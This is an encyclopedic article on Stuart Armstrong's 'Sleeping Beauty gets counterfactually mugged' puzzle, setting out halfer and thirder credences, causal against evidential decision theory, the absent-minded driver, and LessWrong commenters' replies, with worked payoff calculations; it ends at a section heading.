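# "Sleeping Beauty gets counterfactually mugged": Stuart Armstrong's puzzle and updateless anthropic reasoning

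## Sleeping Beauty and counterfactual mugging

*Sleeping Beauty gets counterfactually mugged* is a short decision puzzle that the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted on 26 March 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision-making. Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's choices, offers a player a gamble on a coin toss. Committing in advance to pay Omega is worth £30 on average, and committing to refuse is worth £25. But when Omega asks for the money, Armstrong calculates that paying is worth £20 and refusing £25. He ends by asking readers what they would do, and gives no answer.

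The puzzle combines two thought experiments. The Sleeping Beauty problem is about what a person should believe when she wakes with part of her memory gone. Counterfactual mugging is about whether to pay when being someone who pays would have been rewarded only if a coin had landed the other way.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, describes an experiment that lasts two days. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this beforehand, and every awakening feels the same to her. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief, between 0 and 1) should she give to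 heads?

Halfers answer 1/2. On Sunday Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once however it landed, so she learns nothing about the toss by waking. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends this view, makes the argument with Bayes' theorem. Waking has probability 1 given heads and probability 1 overall, so P(heads | waking) = (1 × 1/2) / 1 = 1/2.

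Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all awakenings would follow heads, and Beauty cannot tell which kind of awakening she is in. Elga also argues for 1/3 without relying on repetition. When Beauty wakes, she is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations deserve equal credence. If she instead learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and she would then be judging a fair coin that had not yet been tossed. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday. This makes all three situations equally likely, so her credence in heads should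 be 1/3.

| Beauty's credence on waking | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| That today is Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, once she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row is uncomfortable for halfers. Learning that it is Monday rules out one tails possibility but not heads, so ordinary updating raises a halfer's credence in heads to 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. The philosopher David Lewis, the best-known halfer, accepted this. Double halfers keep their credence at 1/2 and reject ordinary updating for this kind of news.

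Thirders have their own difficulty, which is that Beauty gives heads 1/2 on Sunday while being certain that she will give it 1/3 on Monday. Elga concedes that she learns no new fact about the world in the meantime, but argues that the question of what day it is now becomes relevant to the coin, because if today is Tuesday, the coin cannot have landed heads. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes the stronger reply to halfers that Beauty does learn something. She was always certain to wake at least once, but her being awake now is not a trivial fact, because on one of the two days she may be asleep. In the paper's example, an outsider gives heads 1/2 until he walks into a laboratory and finds Beauty awake, and then he lowers it to 1/3.

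Each answer follows from a general rule about reasoning from one's own existence. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) states both rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers keep the ordinary probability of each possible world and then reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers in that world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), they reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who, for all they know, might exist. If each awakening counts as an observer, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 and divides the other 1/2 equally between the Monday and Tuesday awakenings under tails. SIA makes all three awakenings equally probable, so heads has a probability of 1/3.

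The question is still unsettled after more than two decades of argument. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends 1/2 by asking which change of belief between Sunday and Monday would leave Beauty's later beliefs as accurate as she can expect. If the coin lands tails, she holds those beliefs on two mornings. Schwarz argues for averaging their accuracy over the two mornings, which yields 1/2, rather than adding it up, which would yield 1/3. Schwarz accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, but denies that rational belief must always match present evidence. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis's version of the view with a case in which Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings. In the dream, she gives 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. When the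 researchers wake her, she can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, which leaves heads with 1/4 out of 3/4, or 1/3. Ackermans also argues that Schwarz's averaging rule has counterintuitive consequences, and counts thirders as the majority in print.

### Bets and beliefs

One way to try to settle the question is to find the odds at which Beauty should bet and infer her credence from them. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it?

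Beauty cannot decide to buy on Monday and decline on Tuesday, because she cannot tell the days apart. What she can choose is a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what she does every time she is in a given situation, including times she cannot distinguish. "Buy whenever the coupon costs less than 60p" is a policy. Its policy value is the expected money from following it, reckoned before the toss. If Beauty buys at a price of £x, she loses x once on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails, so the policy value of buying is

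1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive for any price below £2/3, or about 67p. Suppose instead that the seller charges her for only one coupon and honours only one, however many she buys. The policy value becomes 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x, so the most she should pay is 50p, even though the coin and everything she knows on waking are the same. Armstrong gets the same two prices without changing the payments, by varying what Beauty cares about. She should pay up to 67p if she adds up the gains of her two awakenings, and up to 50p if she averages them.

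So the best price looks like a thirder's when every bet pays and like a halfer's when only one does. Some thirders have nevertheless tried to show that halfers in particular can be exploited with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock built one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday Beauty stakes £15 on tails at even odds, and at each awakening she stakes £10 on heads at even odds. A halfer who bets by her credences considers all these bets fair. She loses £5 however the coin lands, because on heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and on tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice.

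Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. They imagine a bookmaker who offers an even bet on heads after a fair coin has landed. If the coin landed heads, someone has secretly swapped all the money on the table for perfect forgeries, so the winner gets worthless paper. If it landed tails, the money is real. A bettor who knows this should turn the bet down but still believe that heads has a probability of 1/2. The odds she would accept differ from her credence because the size of the bet depends on the result and she cannot see the size. Sleeping Beauty is in the same position, since she gets a second bet only if she is going to lose it.

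There is also a Dutch book against thirders. Schwarz has Beauty accept a bet on Sunday that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. At each awakening she may then say "deal". Saying it costs her $9 on heads and earns her a single payment of $6 on tails, but only if she says it at both awakenings. A thirder who is confident of giving the same answer both times values the deal at about −$9 × 1/3 + $6 × 2/3 = $1, and accepts. Together, the two bets lose her $1 however the coin lands. Betting results therefore favour one credence over the other only once the bets' terms specify how often they pay.

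### Counterfactual mugging

The other half of Armstrong's puzzle, which doesn't involve memory, comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted on LessWrong earlier in the same month. Omega appears, says that it has just tossed a fair coin, and asks for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what a person would do in a situation that never arises, and everyone knows that it does not lie.

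Before the toss, paying is clearly the better policy. Its value is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

against nothing for refusing. After the toss the player knows that the coin landed tails, and paying now just means being $100 poorer. Nesov closes off the easy ways out. Omega will never come back, so there is no reputation to build, and the player is not to take comfort in parallel worlds where the coin fell differently, because in nearly all of them it fell the same way.

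A player who heard of the game early enough could avoid the conflict by precommitting, which means making an arrangement in advance that binds a later choice. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which the player forfeits $1,000 for refusing Omega, which makes paying the $100 cheaper. In Nesov's game, however, the player first hears of the deal after the coin has landed. According to LessWrong's wiki entry, people generally agree that anyone who can precommit should do so, and disagree only about the player who never had the chance.

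In the comments under Nesov's post, one defender of paying asks the reader to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega said it would have handed over $10,000 had it not foreseen a refusal. The defender argues that anyone would then wish to have been the kind of person who pays, which means paying when the bad outcome comes. A sceptic replies that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed, and that paying now cannot raise the chance of a prize.

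Another commenter invents a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. This objection is weaker than it looks. If a player meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better until p reaches about one in three. A player who has already met Omega also has little reason to think that a No-mega is watching. Still, the objection shows that a policy's value depends on a starting view of which situations are likely, and people who favour choosing by policy have to say where that view comes from.

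Neither of the two main theories of rational choice recommends paying. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a merely evidential link between act and outcome does not count. Handing over $100 after tails causes only the loss of $100, so a causal decision theorist keeps the money. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. A player who already knows that the coin landed tails would learn from her own payment only that she was $100 worse off, so an evidential decision theorist also refuses, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* concludes.

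The two theories do come apart over Beauty's coupon. Buying on Monday does not cause her to buy on Tuesday, so under CDT she weighs only the coupon in front of her. But her buying now is excellent evidence that she buys at the other awakening too, if there is one, and under EDT she counts both purchases in the tails case. Combining each theory with each credence gives the highest price she will pay when every coupon counts:

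| | Halfer credence | Thirder credence |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50p | 67p |
| EDT | 67p | 80p |

A policy of buying loses money on average when the price is above 67p. A halfer who follows CDT passes up good purchases, and a thirder who follows EDT makes bad ones. At 80p, the thirder loses 80p on heads and gains only 40p on tails, an average loss of 20p, because she counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her payoff. A halfer who follows EDT and a thirder who follows CDT both use the correct cutoff of 67p. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist using SSA generally makes the same choices as a causal decision theorist using SIA, so we can't infer Beauty's credence from her purchases alone.

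## Armstrong's puzzle and the replies it drew

### The rules

Armstrong kept the coin toss and the honest predictor, Omega, from *Counterfactual Mugging* but changed the payoffs and added amnesia. If the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the player to check whether she would hand over £100 if asked, and sends her £260 if she would and nothing if she would not. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks her for £100. If she refuses, she gets £50 in compensation and Omega does not ask again. If she pays, she falls asleep and wakes the next day with no memory of the day before, and Omega asks her for £100 again.

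| Coin | Player who pays | Player who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Omega simulates her and sends £260 | Omega simulates her and sends nothing |
| Tails | Omega asks twice and takes £200 in all | Omega asks once and gives her £50 |

Omega also gives the sedative and the amnesia drug to people who refuse. One commenter on the post wanted to refuse because a forgotten day was worth well over £25 to them, but they would forget the day even if they refused.

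Omega also treats anyone who would decide with a randomising device as a refuser. Without this rule, a player could earn more by randomising than by always paying or always refusing. Suppose Omega instead sent the £260 with the probability that the player would have paid, and gave £50 for a refusal on either day. A player who tossed her own coin at every request would then gain £65 on average from the heads side and lose £18.75 from the tails side, for a net gain of £46.25.

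### Before the toss and after it

Suppose that Omega explains all this before tossing the coin. The policy value of paying is

1/2 × £260 − 1/2 × £200 = £30,

and the policy value of refusing is

1/2 × £0 + 1/2 × £50 = £25.

A player who can bind herself in advance should therefore commit to paying. But the £5 margin depends on treating every pound as equally valuable, as the puzzle does. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, argues that Beauty should follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the growth rate of her wealth rather than the expected value of her bets. In Armstrong's puzzle, that would mean maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth. A player who starts with £W would then commit to paying only if (W + 260)(W − 200) exceeds W(W + 50), which requires W to exceed £5,200.

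When Omega asks for the money in Nesov's game, the player already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying looks pointless. Armstrong uses a standard way around this, in which the player reasons as if she did not know whether she was real or simulated. If she is the simulation, her answer determines whether Omega sends the prize. In Nesov's game, each possibility has a probability of 1/2, so paying is worth $4,950, exactly its value as a policy.

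The same device works in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a smaller prize behind. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, observe that a player who might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take only the closed box, because her choice may cause the predictor to fill it. They generalize this reasoning to similar problems and prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT then recommends include the one with the highest policy value.

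In Armstrong's puzzle, however, the device gives an answer that conflicts with the policy values. A player who pays could be in any of three situations: the simulation, the first real day or the second real day. Armstrong gives each a probability of 1/3, as a thirder would, so paying is worth

1/3 × (£260 − £100 − £100) = £20.

A player who refuses can only be in the simulation or the first real day, because Omega does not ask a refuser twice. With equal odds again, refusing is worth

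1/2 × (£0 + £50) = £25.

The player who would gladly have committed to paying now finds that refusing is better by £5. Armstrong defends the equal odds by warning that Omega can inflict a guaranteed loss on anyone who departs from them. This defence is weaker than it seems, because there are Dutch books against both thirders and halfers. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that being vulnerable to such a loss does not make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

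Armstrong leaves the question open and endorses neither calculation.

### Counting decisions

The main reply in the comments is that Armstrong's figures leave out how often the player decides. A payer makes one decision on heads, as a simulation, and two on tails, so she expects to make 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2 decisions. A refuser makes one decision however the coin lands. Multiplying Armstrong's figures by these numbers gives back the policy values, £20 × 3/2 = £30 for paying and £25 × 1 = £25 for refusing.

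A later comment explains why this works. A policy's expected total is the sum of the payoffs in each situation, each multiplied by the expected number of times the player will be in that situation. For a player who pays, that number is 1/2 for each of the three situations, since each occurs once on one side of the coin. Armstrong's 1/3 is the probability that any particular decision of hers belongs to a given situation. Her expected number of decisions is 3/2, and 1/3 × 3/2 = 1/2.

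The £20 is therefore an average per decision, the expected payoff divided among the decisions. Comparing it with the refuser's £25 is like comparing the hourly rates of two jobs with different hours. A job that pays £20 an hour for an hour and a half brings in £30, which is more than a job that pays £25 for a single hour.

In ordinary Sleeping Beauty bets, leaving out the number of decisions doesn't change which option is best, because Beauty wakes equally often whether she bets or not. *Revealing the Beauty behind the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2014) considers a bet that costs $10 at each awakening and pays $60 if the coin landed heads. A thirder values it at 1/3 × $50 − 2/3 × $10 = $10, while the expected gain over the whole experiment is 1/2 × $50 − 1/2 × $20 = $15. The two figures again differ by a factor of 3/2, but this factor applies equally to all her options.

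*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves a general version of this. When the payoffs from separate awakenings add up, a thirder who follows CDT maximises her expected total, while a halfer who follows CDT may not, as with Beauty's coupon. This supports Armstrong's equal odds, but the proof covers only cases where the number of awakenings depends on chance alone, and in his puzzle it also depends on what the player does.

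One participant in the thread accepted the 3/2 arithmetic but denied that it removes the paradox, arguing that the player should not multiply by 3/2 because she faces only one decision when Omega asks for the money. She does face only one decision, but it doesn't follow that she should compare £20 with £25. The £20 comes from assigning a probability of 1/3 to being in the simulation, and the £25 from assigning 1/2. She has not decided yet and cannot hold both credences at once, so she can't use the difference between the figures to work out what she would gain by refusing.

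Another commenter criticised the 3/2 correction from the opposite side, objecting that it combines probabilities defined over three awakenings with a count of coin tosses. A standard calculation would use a single set of states with one probability for each, and the commenter said that putting the argument in that form makes it a halfer's. A third participant reasoned this way. The player is either in "heads, simulated" or in "tails, real", each with probability 1/2, and in the tails case paying costs her the full £200. That gives £30 against £25 with no division by three.

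Commenters who tried to value paying for themselves came up with figures ranging from −£13.33 to £80. The spread comes from two separate choices. One is whether to use a halfer's or a thirder's credences. The other is whether the player, on a real day, should count only the £100 that Omega is asking for now or also the £100 that she pays on the other day. All the combinations are as follows:

| Value of paying | Counting only the present payment | Counting both payments |
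|---|---|---|
| Thirder | £20 | −£46.67 |
| Halfer | £80 | £30 |

The −£13.33 came from a thirder's calculation that counted both payments on the first real day but only one on the second. Refusing is worth £25 in every version, because a refuser faces only two situations, which halfers and thirders both consider equally likely.

With Beauty's coupon, a thirder who counted only the current purchase and a halfer who counted both purchases always made the same choice. Here the thirder refuses to pay, because £20 is less than £25, but the halfer pays.

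A defender of Armstrong's method argued that giving every awakening equal odds nearly always yields the right answer, but fails here because the number of awakenings depends on the player's own decision, as it does in the older absent-minded driver problem. To show this, the defender changed the rules so that Omega asks again on the second day whatever the player answered on the first, but still pays the £50 only once. Refusers now face three situations too, and their average falls to £50/3, or about £16.67. Payers still get £20, so both calculations favour paying.

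The commenter who had declined to divide by three took this as an admission. If a shortcut works only under an assumption that the puzzle violates, then the calculation is mistaken and there is no paradox. The defender's example keeps both the simulation and the amnesia, so it does show that these two are not enough to produce the conflict.

### Three tests of the per-decision average

Several commenters changed the puzzle in ways that should not affect the choice and checked whether the calculations agreed. These variants provide a test of whether the per-decision average is a good guide to action.

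One commenter proposed dividing the loss into smaller payments. Suppose that on tails Omega asks for £20 on each of ten consecutive days, with amnesia each night, instead of £100 on each of two days. A payer still loses £200, so the policy values stay at £30 and £25. But she now has eleven possible situations, and her average falls to (£260 − £200)/11, or about £5.45. If Omega instead asked once for £200, the average would be (£260 − £200)/2 = £30, and paying would win. The commenter concluded that a method is bogus if its advice depends on how Omega divides the same penalty. That conclusion is hard to dispute if the player cares only about the total amount of money, as Armstrong's does.

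Another commenter asked what would happen if Omega requested £125 on each of the two tails days and gave refusers nothing. Compared with the original puzzle, the player loses an extra £50 on tails whatever she does. This lowers both policy values by £25, to £5 for paying and £0 for refusing. An unavoidable loss should not change the ranking of the options, but this one removes the conflict by making paying better per decision as well, with an average of £3.33 against £0 for refusing. The refuser's average falls by the full £25, while the payer's loss is spread over 3/2 decisions, so her average falls by only £16.67. Any deduction of more than £15 from each policy value would reverse the order of the averages.

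The thread also considered what happens if Omega runs more than one simulation. One commenter worked out the case of two, crediting each with the full £260. Paying then averages 1/4 × (£260 + £260 − £100 − £100) = £80, and refusing averages 1/3 × £50 = £16.67. This counts the prize twice, though Omega sends it only once. Someone replied that the number of copies makes no difference if the return is divided by that number. Crediting each simulation with £130 does indeed give averages of £15 for paying and £16.67 for refusing, so the conflict remains.

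But extending the commenter's question to larger numbers shows that the reply is not true in general. Let Omega run k simulations, each credited with 1/k of the heads payoff. A payer has k + 2 possible situations and a refuser has k + 1, so the averages in pounds are

60/(k + 2) for paying and 50/(k + 1) for refusing.

Refusing gives the higher average when k is 1, 2 or 3. At k = 4 both averages are £10, and for any larger k, paying gives the higher average. Each additional simulation adds a decision to both policies without changing the money at stake, so the payer's extra awakening affects the average less. The policy value of paying is 6/5 that of refusing, so paying has the higher average whenever payers face fewer than 6/5 as many decisions as refusers.

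| Version | Policy value: pay / refuse | Per-decision average: pay / refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's puzzle | £30 / £25 | £20 / £25 |
| Omega asks on the second day regardless | £30 / £25 | £20 / £16.67 |
| One request for £200 | £30 / £25 | £30 / £25 |
| Ten requests for £20 | £30 / £25 | £5.45 / £25 |
| Two requests for £125, nothing for refusers | £5 / £0 | £3.33 / £0 |
| Five simulations sharing the heads payoff | £30 / £25 | £8.57 / £8.33 |

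In every row, paying has a policy value £5 higher than not paying. Whether paying also has the higher average varies between rows, for reasons unrelated to how much money the player ends up with.

### Sleeping Beauty alone, a single decision, or a promise

Some replies questioned Armstrong's framing of the puzzle. One commenter argued that it is purely a Sleeping Beauty problem, in which the counterfactual mugging plays no part. In the commenter's version, Omega doesn't simulate anyone. On heads, it asks the player for £100 in person and gives her back £360 if she agrees, a gain of £260. Nothing happens if she refuses. The tails rules stay the same. The payoffs and numbers of decisions all match Armstrong's, so the calculations still conflict without any prediction, giving £30 against £25 in advance and £20 against £25 when Omega asks.

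One commenter replied that the decision still depends on both problems, because a player who does not care about what would have happened on heads will also keep her money. The two versions differ in what the player can know. In Armstrong's, a player who is sure she is not a simulation knows that the coin landed tails and that paying will only cost her money. In the modified version, she cannot know how the coin landed. Another commenter denied that there is any such thing as a "simulated you", but the modified version does not depend on whether there is.

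A different reply was that the player makes only one decision. Omega has to be able to predict her answer, so she cannot say yes on one day and no on the other. If she decides to pay, she decides for both days, and she might as well be handing over £200 once with no amnesia. The commenter concluded that the scenario is incoherent because it treats the two days as separate decisions. That goes too far, since Omega does ask twice and the player does answer twice. But she cannot make the two answers differ, which is a good reason to value them together.

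The simplest advice was that if the deal is worthwhile overall, the player should promise at the start to accept it, then keep her word when Omega comes, without recalculating. Someone objected that game theorists give no weight to a promise someone can break without consequences, which is why stories about Omega often have it leave for a distant galaxy afterwards. The reply was that real people don't disappear after one transaction, and that being someone who breaks promises whenever it seems useful does harm beyond any one broken promise. But an explicit promise requires Omega to explain the deal beforehand, which does not happen in *Counterfactual Mugging*.

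## When the number of awakenings depends on the choice

Paying in Armstrong's puzzle leads to a second request, which the player cannot tell from the first. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described a simpler problem of this kind, the absent-minded driver, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. He therefore has to follow the same policy at both.

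Suppose he cannot randomise. Always exiting takes him to the dangerous area, so he plans to continue and sleep at the motel. But when he reaches an exit, it seems equally likely to be either one, and leaving now is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, better than the motel. He wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. He would also want to abandon a plan to exit, because a driver who always exits never reaches the second exit, so he must be at the first, where he should continue.

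Now let him continue with probability p at each exit. The policy value is

p² + 4p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. On the road, he can reason that he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on a fraction p of trips, so the probability that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + p). Averaging the expected payoff over the two exits with these weights gives

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

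which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Piccione and Rubinstein derive yet another figure by having the driver choose p for both exits while holding fixed his belief about where he is. The only policy that he then has no wish to revise is p = 4/9.

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend 0.53 as the right choice on the road. They divide the journey into two periods and list six possibilities, one for each combination of period and final destination. In one of them, it is the second period and the driver has already turned off into the dangerous area. Seeing an exit rules this out, so he learns something, and ordinary updating gives a probability of 1/(1 + p) that he is at the first exit. Whether he needs new information is disputed, since Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, hold that absent-mindedness can change probabilities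 without it.

Milano and Perea support their updating rule with a theorem about bets. Before the trip, the driver bets on whether it will end safely, at home or at the motel. He bets on this again at each exit he reaches, so he makes the second bet twice on every trip that ends safely. They prove that he avoids a guaranteed loss only if his odds on a safe ending double when he sees an exit. If he continues with probability 2/3, the odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1. They conclude that the right probability of continuing is 2/3 for a driver who must fix his policy in the bar and 0.53 for one who decides on the road. They argue that the change is a rational response to evidence, and that a driver who committed himself to 2/3 would regret it at the exit.

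The commenter pengvado made the main objection under a 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai about the problem. The average is the right quantity for separate bets at each exit, but it counts the trip's single payoff twice if the driver reaches both exits. The betting theorem supports the driver's credence, but because of this double counting it doesn't show that he should choose p to maximise an average over exits. If he does, he earns about 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33.

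Correcting the double count is not enough, however. Trips that end at the first exit pay nothing, so every trip that pays reaches both exits and is counted twice, which makes 8p − 6p² exactly twice the policy value. Halving it leaves the policy value divided by 1 + p, the expected number of exits reached, and this quotient still peaks at 0.53. Continuing more often increases the number of exits the driver reaches, just as paying increases the number of decisions in Armstrong's puzzle. In both cases, dividing by that number makes the better policy look worse.

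The average is the right guide in some situations. In a comment on another LessWrong post, dadadarren's *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities* (2021), JBlack imagines a lottery that assigns a different driver to each intersection the car visits and pays each driver the full winnings. Turning off at the first of 1,000 intersections pays $100, at the second nothing, and at any later one $101. A single driver who turns off with 2% probability at each intersection averages $99, so he should always turn off at the first and take the $100. In the lottery, the 2% policy gives each driver an expected $100.92, because most of the drivers who decide are far down the road. The lottery differs from Piccione and Rubinstein's problem, in which one driver makes all the decisions and collects once.

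### One exit or both

The credences used to derive 0.53 are not enough to justify it. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, and so gives the first exit a credence of 3/5. Suppose also that he considers only what to do at this exit, taking his behaviour at the other one as given. Exiting has an expected value of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

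Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry gave this answer in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) and concluded that the example contains no paradox. They argued that a driver can determine his action only at the exit where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein were unconvinced. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked why the driver should assume that changing his mind at one exit has no bearing on what he does at the other, when he will face identical circumstances there. Milano and Perea similarly argue that the driver is the same person with the same powers of reasoning at each exit, so if he changes his mind at one, he probably does so at the other.

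This is the dispute between CDT and EDT. Under CDT, the driver holds his other decision fixed, while under EDT he treats his current decision as evidence about the other one. Milano and Perea note that Schwarz had already obtained both figures this way in 2015, getting 2/3 from CDT and 0.53 from EDT with thirder credences.

### Four ways to play Armstrong's puzzle

We can analyze Armstrong's puzzle the same way, by pairing each decision theory with each credence. His rules don't specify what happens to a player who pays on the first real day and refuses on the second, so we assume that she gets no £50.

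Under EDT, the player counts both payments whenever she is real. A halfer who pays gives the simulation a credence of 1/2 and each real day 1/4. Paying is therefore worth 1/2 × £260 − 1/2 × £200 = £30, while refusing is worth £25, so she pays. A thirder who pays gives each situation a credence of 1/3. Paying is then worth 1/3 × (£260 − £200 − £200) = −£46.67, so she refuses.

Under CDT, the player asks what she would gain by departing from her policy just once. A policy is stable if, once she expects to follow it, no single departure looks better. The gains and losses are as follows:

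| Where she is | A settled payer refuses once | A settled refuser pays once |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −£260 | +£260 |
| First real day | +£250 | −£150 |
| Second real day | +£100 | (never arises) |

A payer who refuses on the first real day gets £50 instead of losing £200. A refuser who pays on the first real day gives up the £50 and loses £100, then refuses on the second day.

For a thirder, neither policy is stable, because she can expect to gain by departing from it. If she expects to pay, refusing once gains her (−£260 + £250 + £100)/3 = £30 on average. If she expects to refuse, paying once gains her (£260 − £150)/2 = £55. A halfer also gains £55 by departing from a policy of refusing, but departing from a policy of paying changes her expected payoff by 1/2 × (−£260) + 1/4 × £250 + 1/4 × £100 = −£42.50, so she settles on paying.

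| | Halfer credence | Thirder credence |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pays | Refuses |
| CDT | Settles on paying | Has no stable choice |

If Omega did give £50 for refusing on the second day, the CDT figures would change but all four results would stay the same. The thirder under CDT is in the same position as the driver who cannot randomise. That driver wants to exit if he expects to continue, and to continue if he expects to exit. Armstrong's comparison of £20 with £25 does not show this instability.

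### Allowing the player to randomise

Suppose now that Omega drops its rule against randomising, and that the player pays with probability p at every request, simulated or real. The heads side is worth 1/2 × £260p. On tails she gets £50 with probability 1 − p, pays £100 with probability p, and pays another £100 with probability p². In pounds, the policy value is

130p + 1/2 × [50(1 − p) − 100p − 100p²] = 25 + 55p − 50p².

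This is highest at p = 0.55, where it is about £40.13, well above the £30 for always paying. (The earlier figure of £46.25 for tossing a fair coin assumed that Omega also gives the £50 on the second day. Without that payment, tossing a coin is worth £40.)

This policy is also stable for a thirder who follows CDT. At p = 0.55, she reaches the second real day 55% as often as the first, so she weights the simulation, the first day and the second day in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.55. Paying instead of refusing gains her £260 in the simulation. On the first day it costs her £205, which is the £50 she gives up, the £100 she pays and the £55 she expects to pay the next day. On the second day it costs her £100. The weighted total is £260 − £205 − £55 = £0, so she has no reason to prefer either answer.

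Piccione and Rubinstein proved that whenever the player can randomise, the policy with the highest value is stable for a thirder who follows CDT. Raising p slightly makes the player slightly more likely to pay in every situation, so the policy value changes by the effect of paying in each situation, multiplied by the expected number of times she is there. A thirder's credences are proportional to those expected numbers, so her gain from paying once is the slope of the policy value divided by her expected number of decisions. In Armstrong's puzzle, the slope is 55 − 100p and the expected number of decisions is 1 + p/2. If the policy value is highest somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1, the slope there is zero, so she gains nothing by paying or by refusing. If it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, the slope may not be zero, but she still gains nothing by deviating.

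Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, build this into their definition of a CDT equilibrium. For each situation in a set that the player cannot tell apart, they multiply the probability of reaching it by the expected payoff from taking a given act there and following the policy everywhere else. They then add up the results. A policy is an equilibrium if no alternative act, random or not, increases this total. They do not rescale the probabilities into credences that sum to 1. With this definition, CDT equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. They search for these equilibria because finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general.

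The converse of the theorem is false, since a stable policy can be far from the best one. In an example that dadadarren takes from Aumann, Hart and Perry, a driver passes up to three intersections. The driver gets 7 for turning off at the first, nothing at the second and 22 at the third, and gets 2 for going past all three. Always turning off is worth 7. Continuing with probability 1/2 is also stable, but it is worth only 6.5. Averaging over intersections gives this policy a value of 50/7, or about 7.14, so it looks better than always turning off.

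The theorem doesn't cover Armstrong's puzzle, because it requires the simulation to pay with the same probability as the real player. Under Omega's rule against randomising, every randomiser counts as a refuser, so Omega predicts "refuse" for every p below 1 and "pay" at p = 1. For any p below 1, Beauty can still pay on tails but never wins the prize on heads, so the policy value in pounds is 25 − 75p − 50p². It falls from £25 at p = 0 towards −£100 as p approaches 1, then jumps to £30 at p = 1. Always paying is again the best policy, and for a thirder who follows CDT it is again unstable.

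Piccione and Rubinstein defend a ban on randomising in their own example. In their reply to critics, they argue that the driver's paradox is strongest when he cannot randomise, and that a definition of rational choice should not assume that random devices are always available. They also prove that randomising can do better than every fixed choice only if the player may face the same situation twice without knowing it.

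### Payoffs that add up

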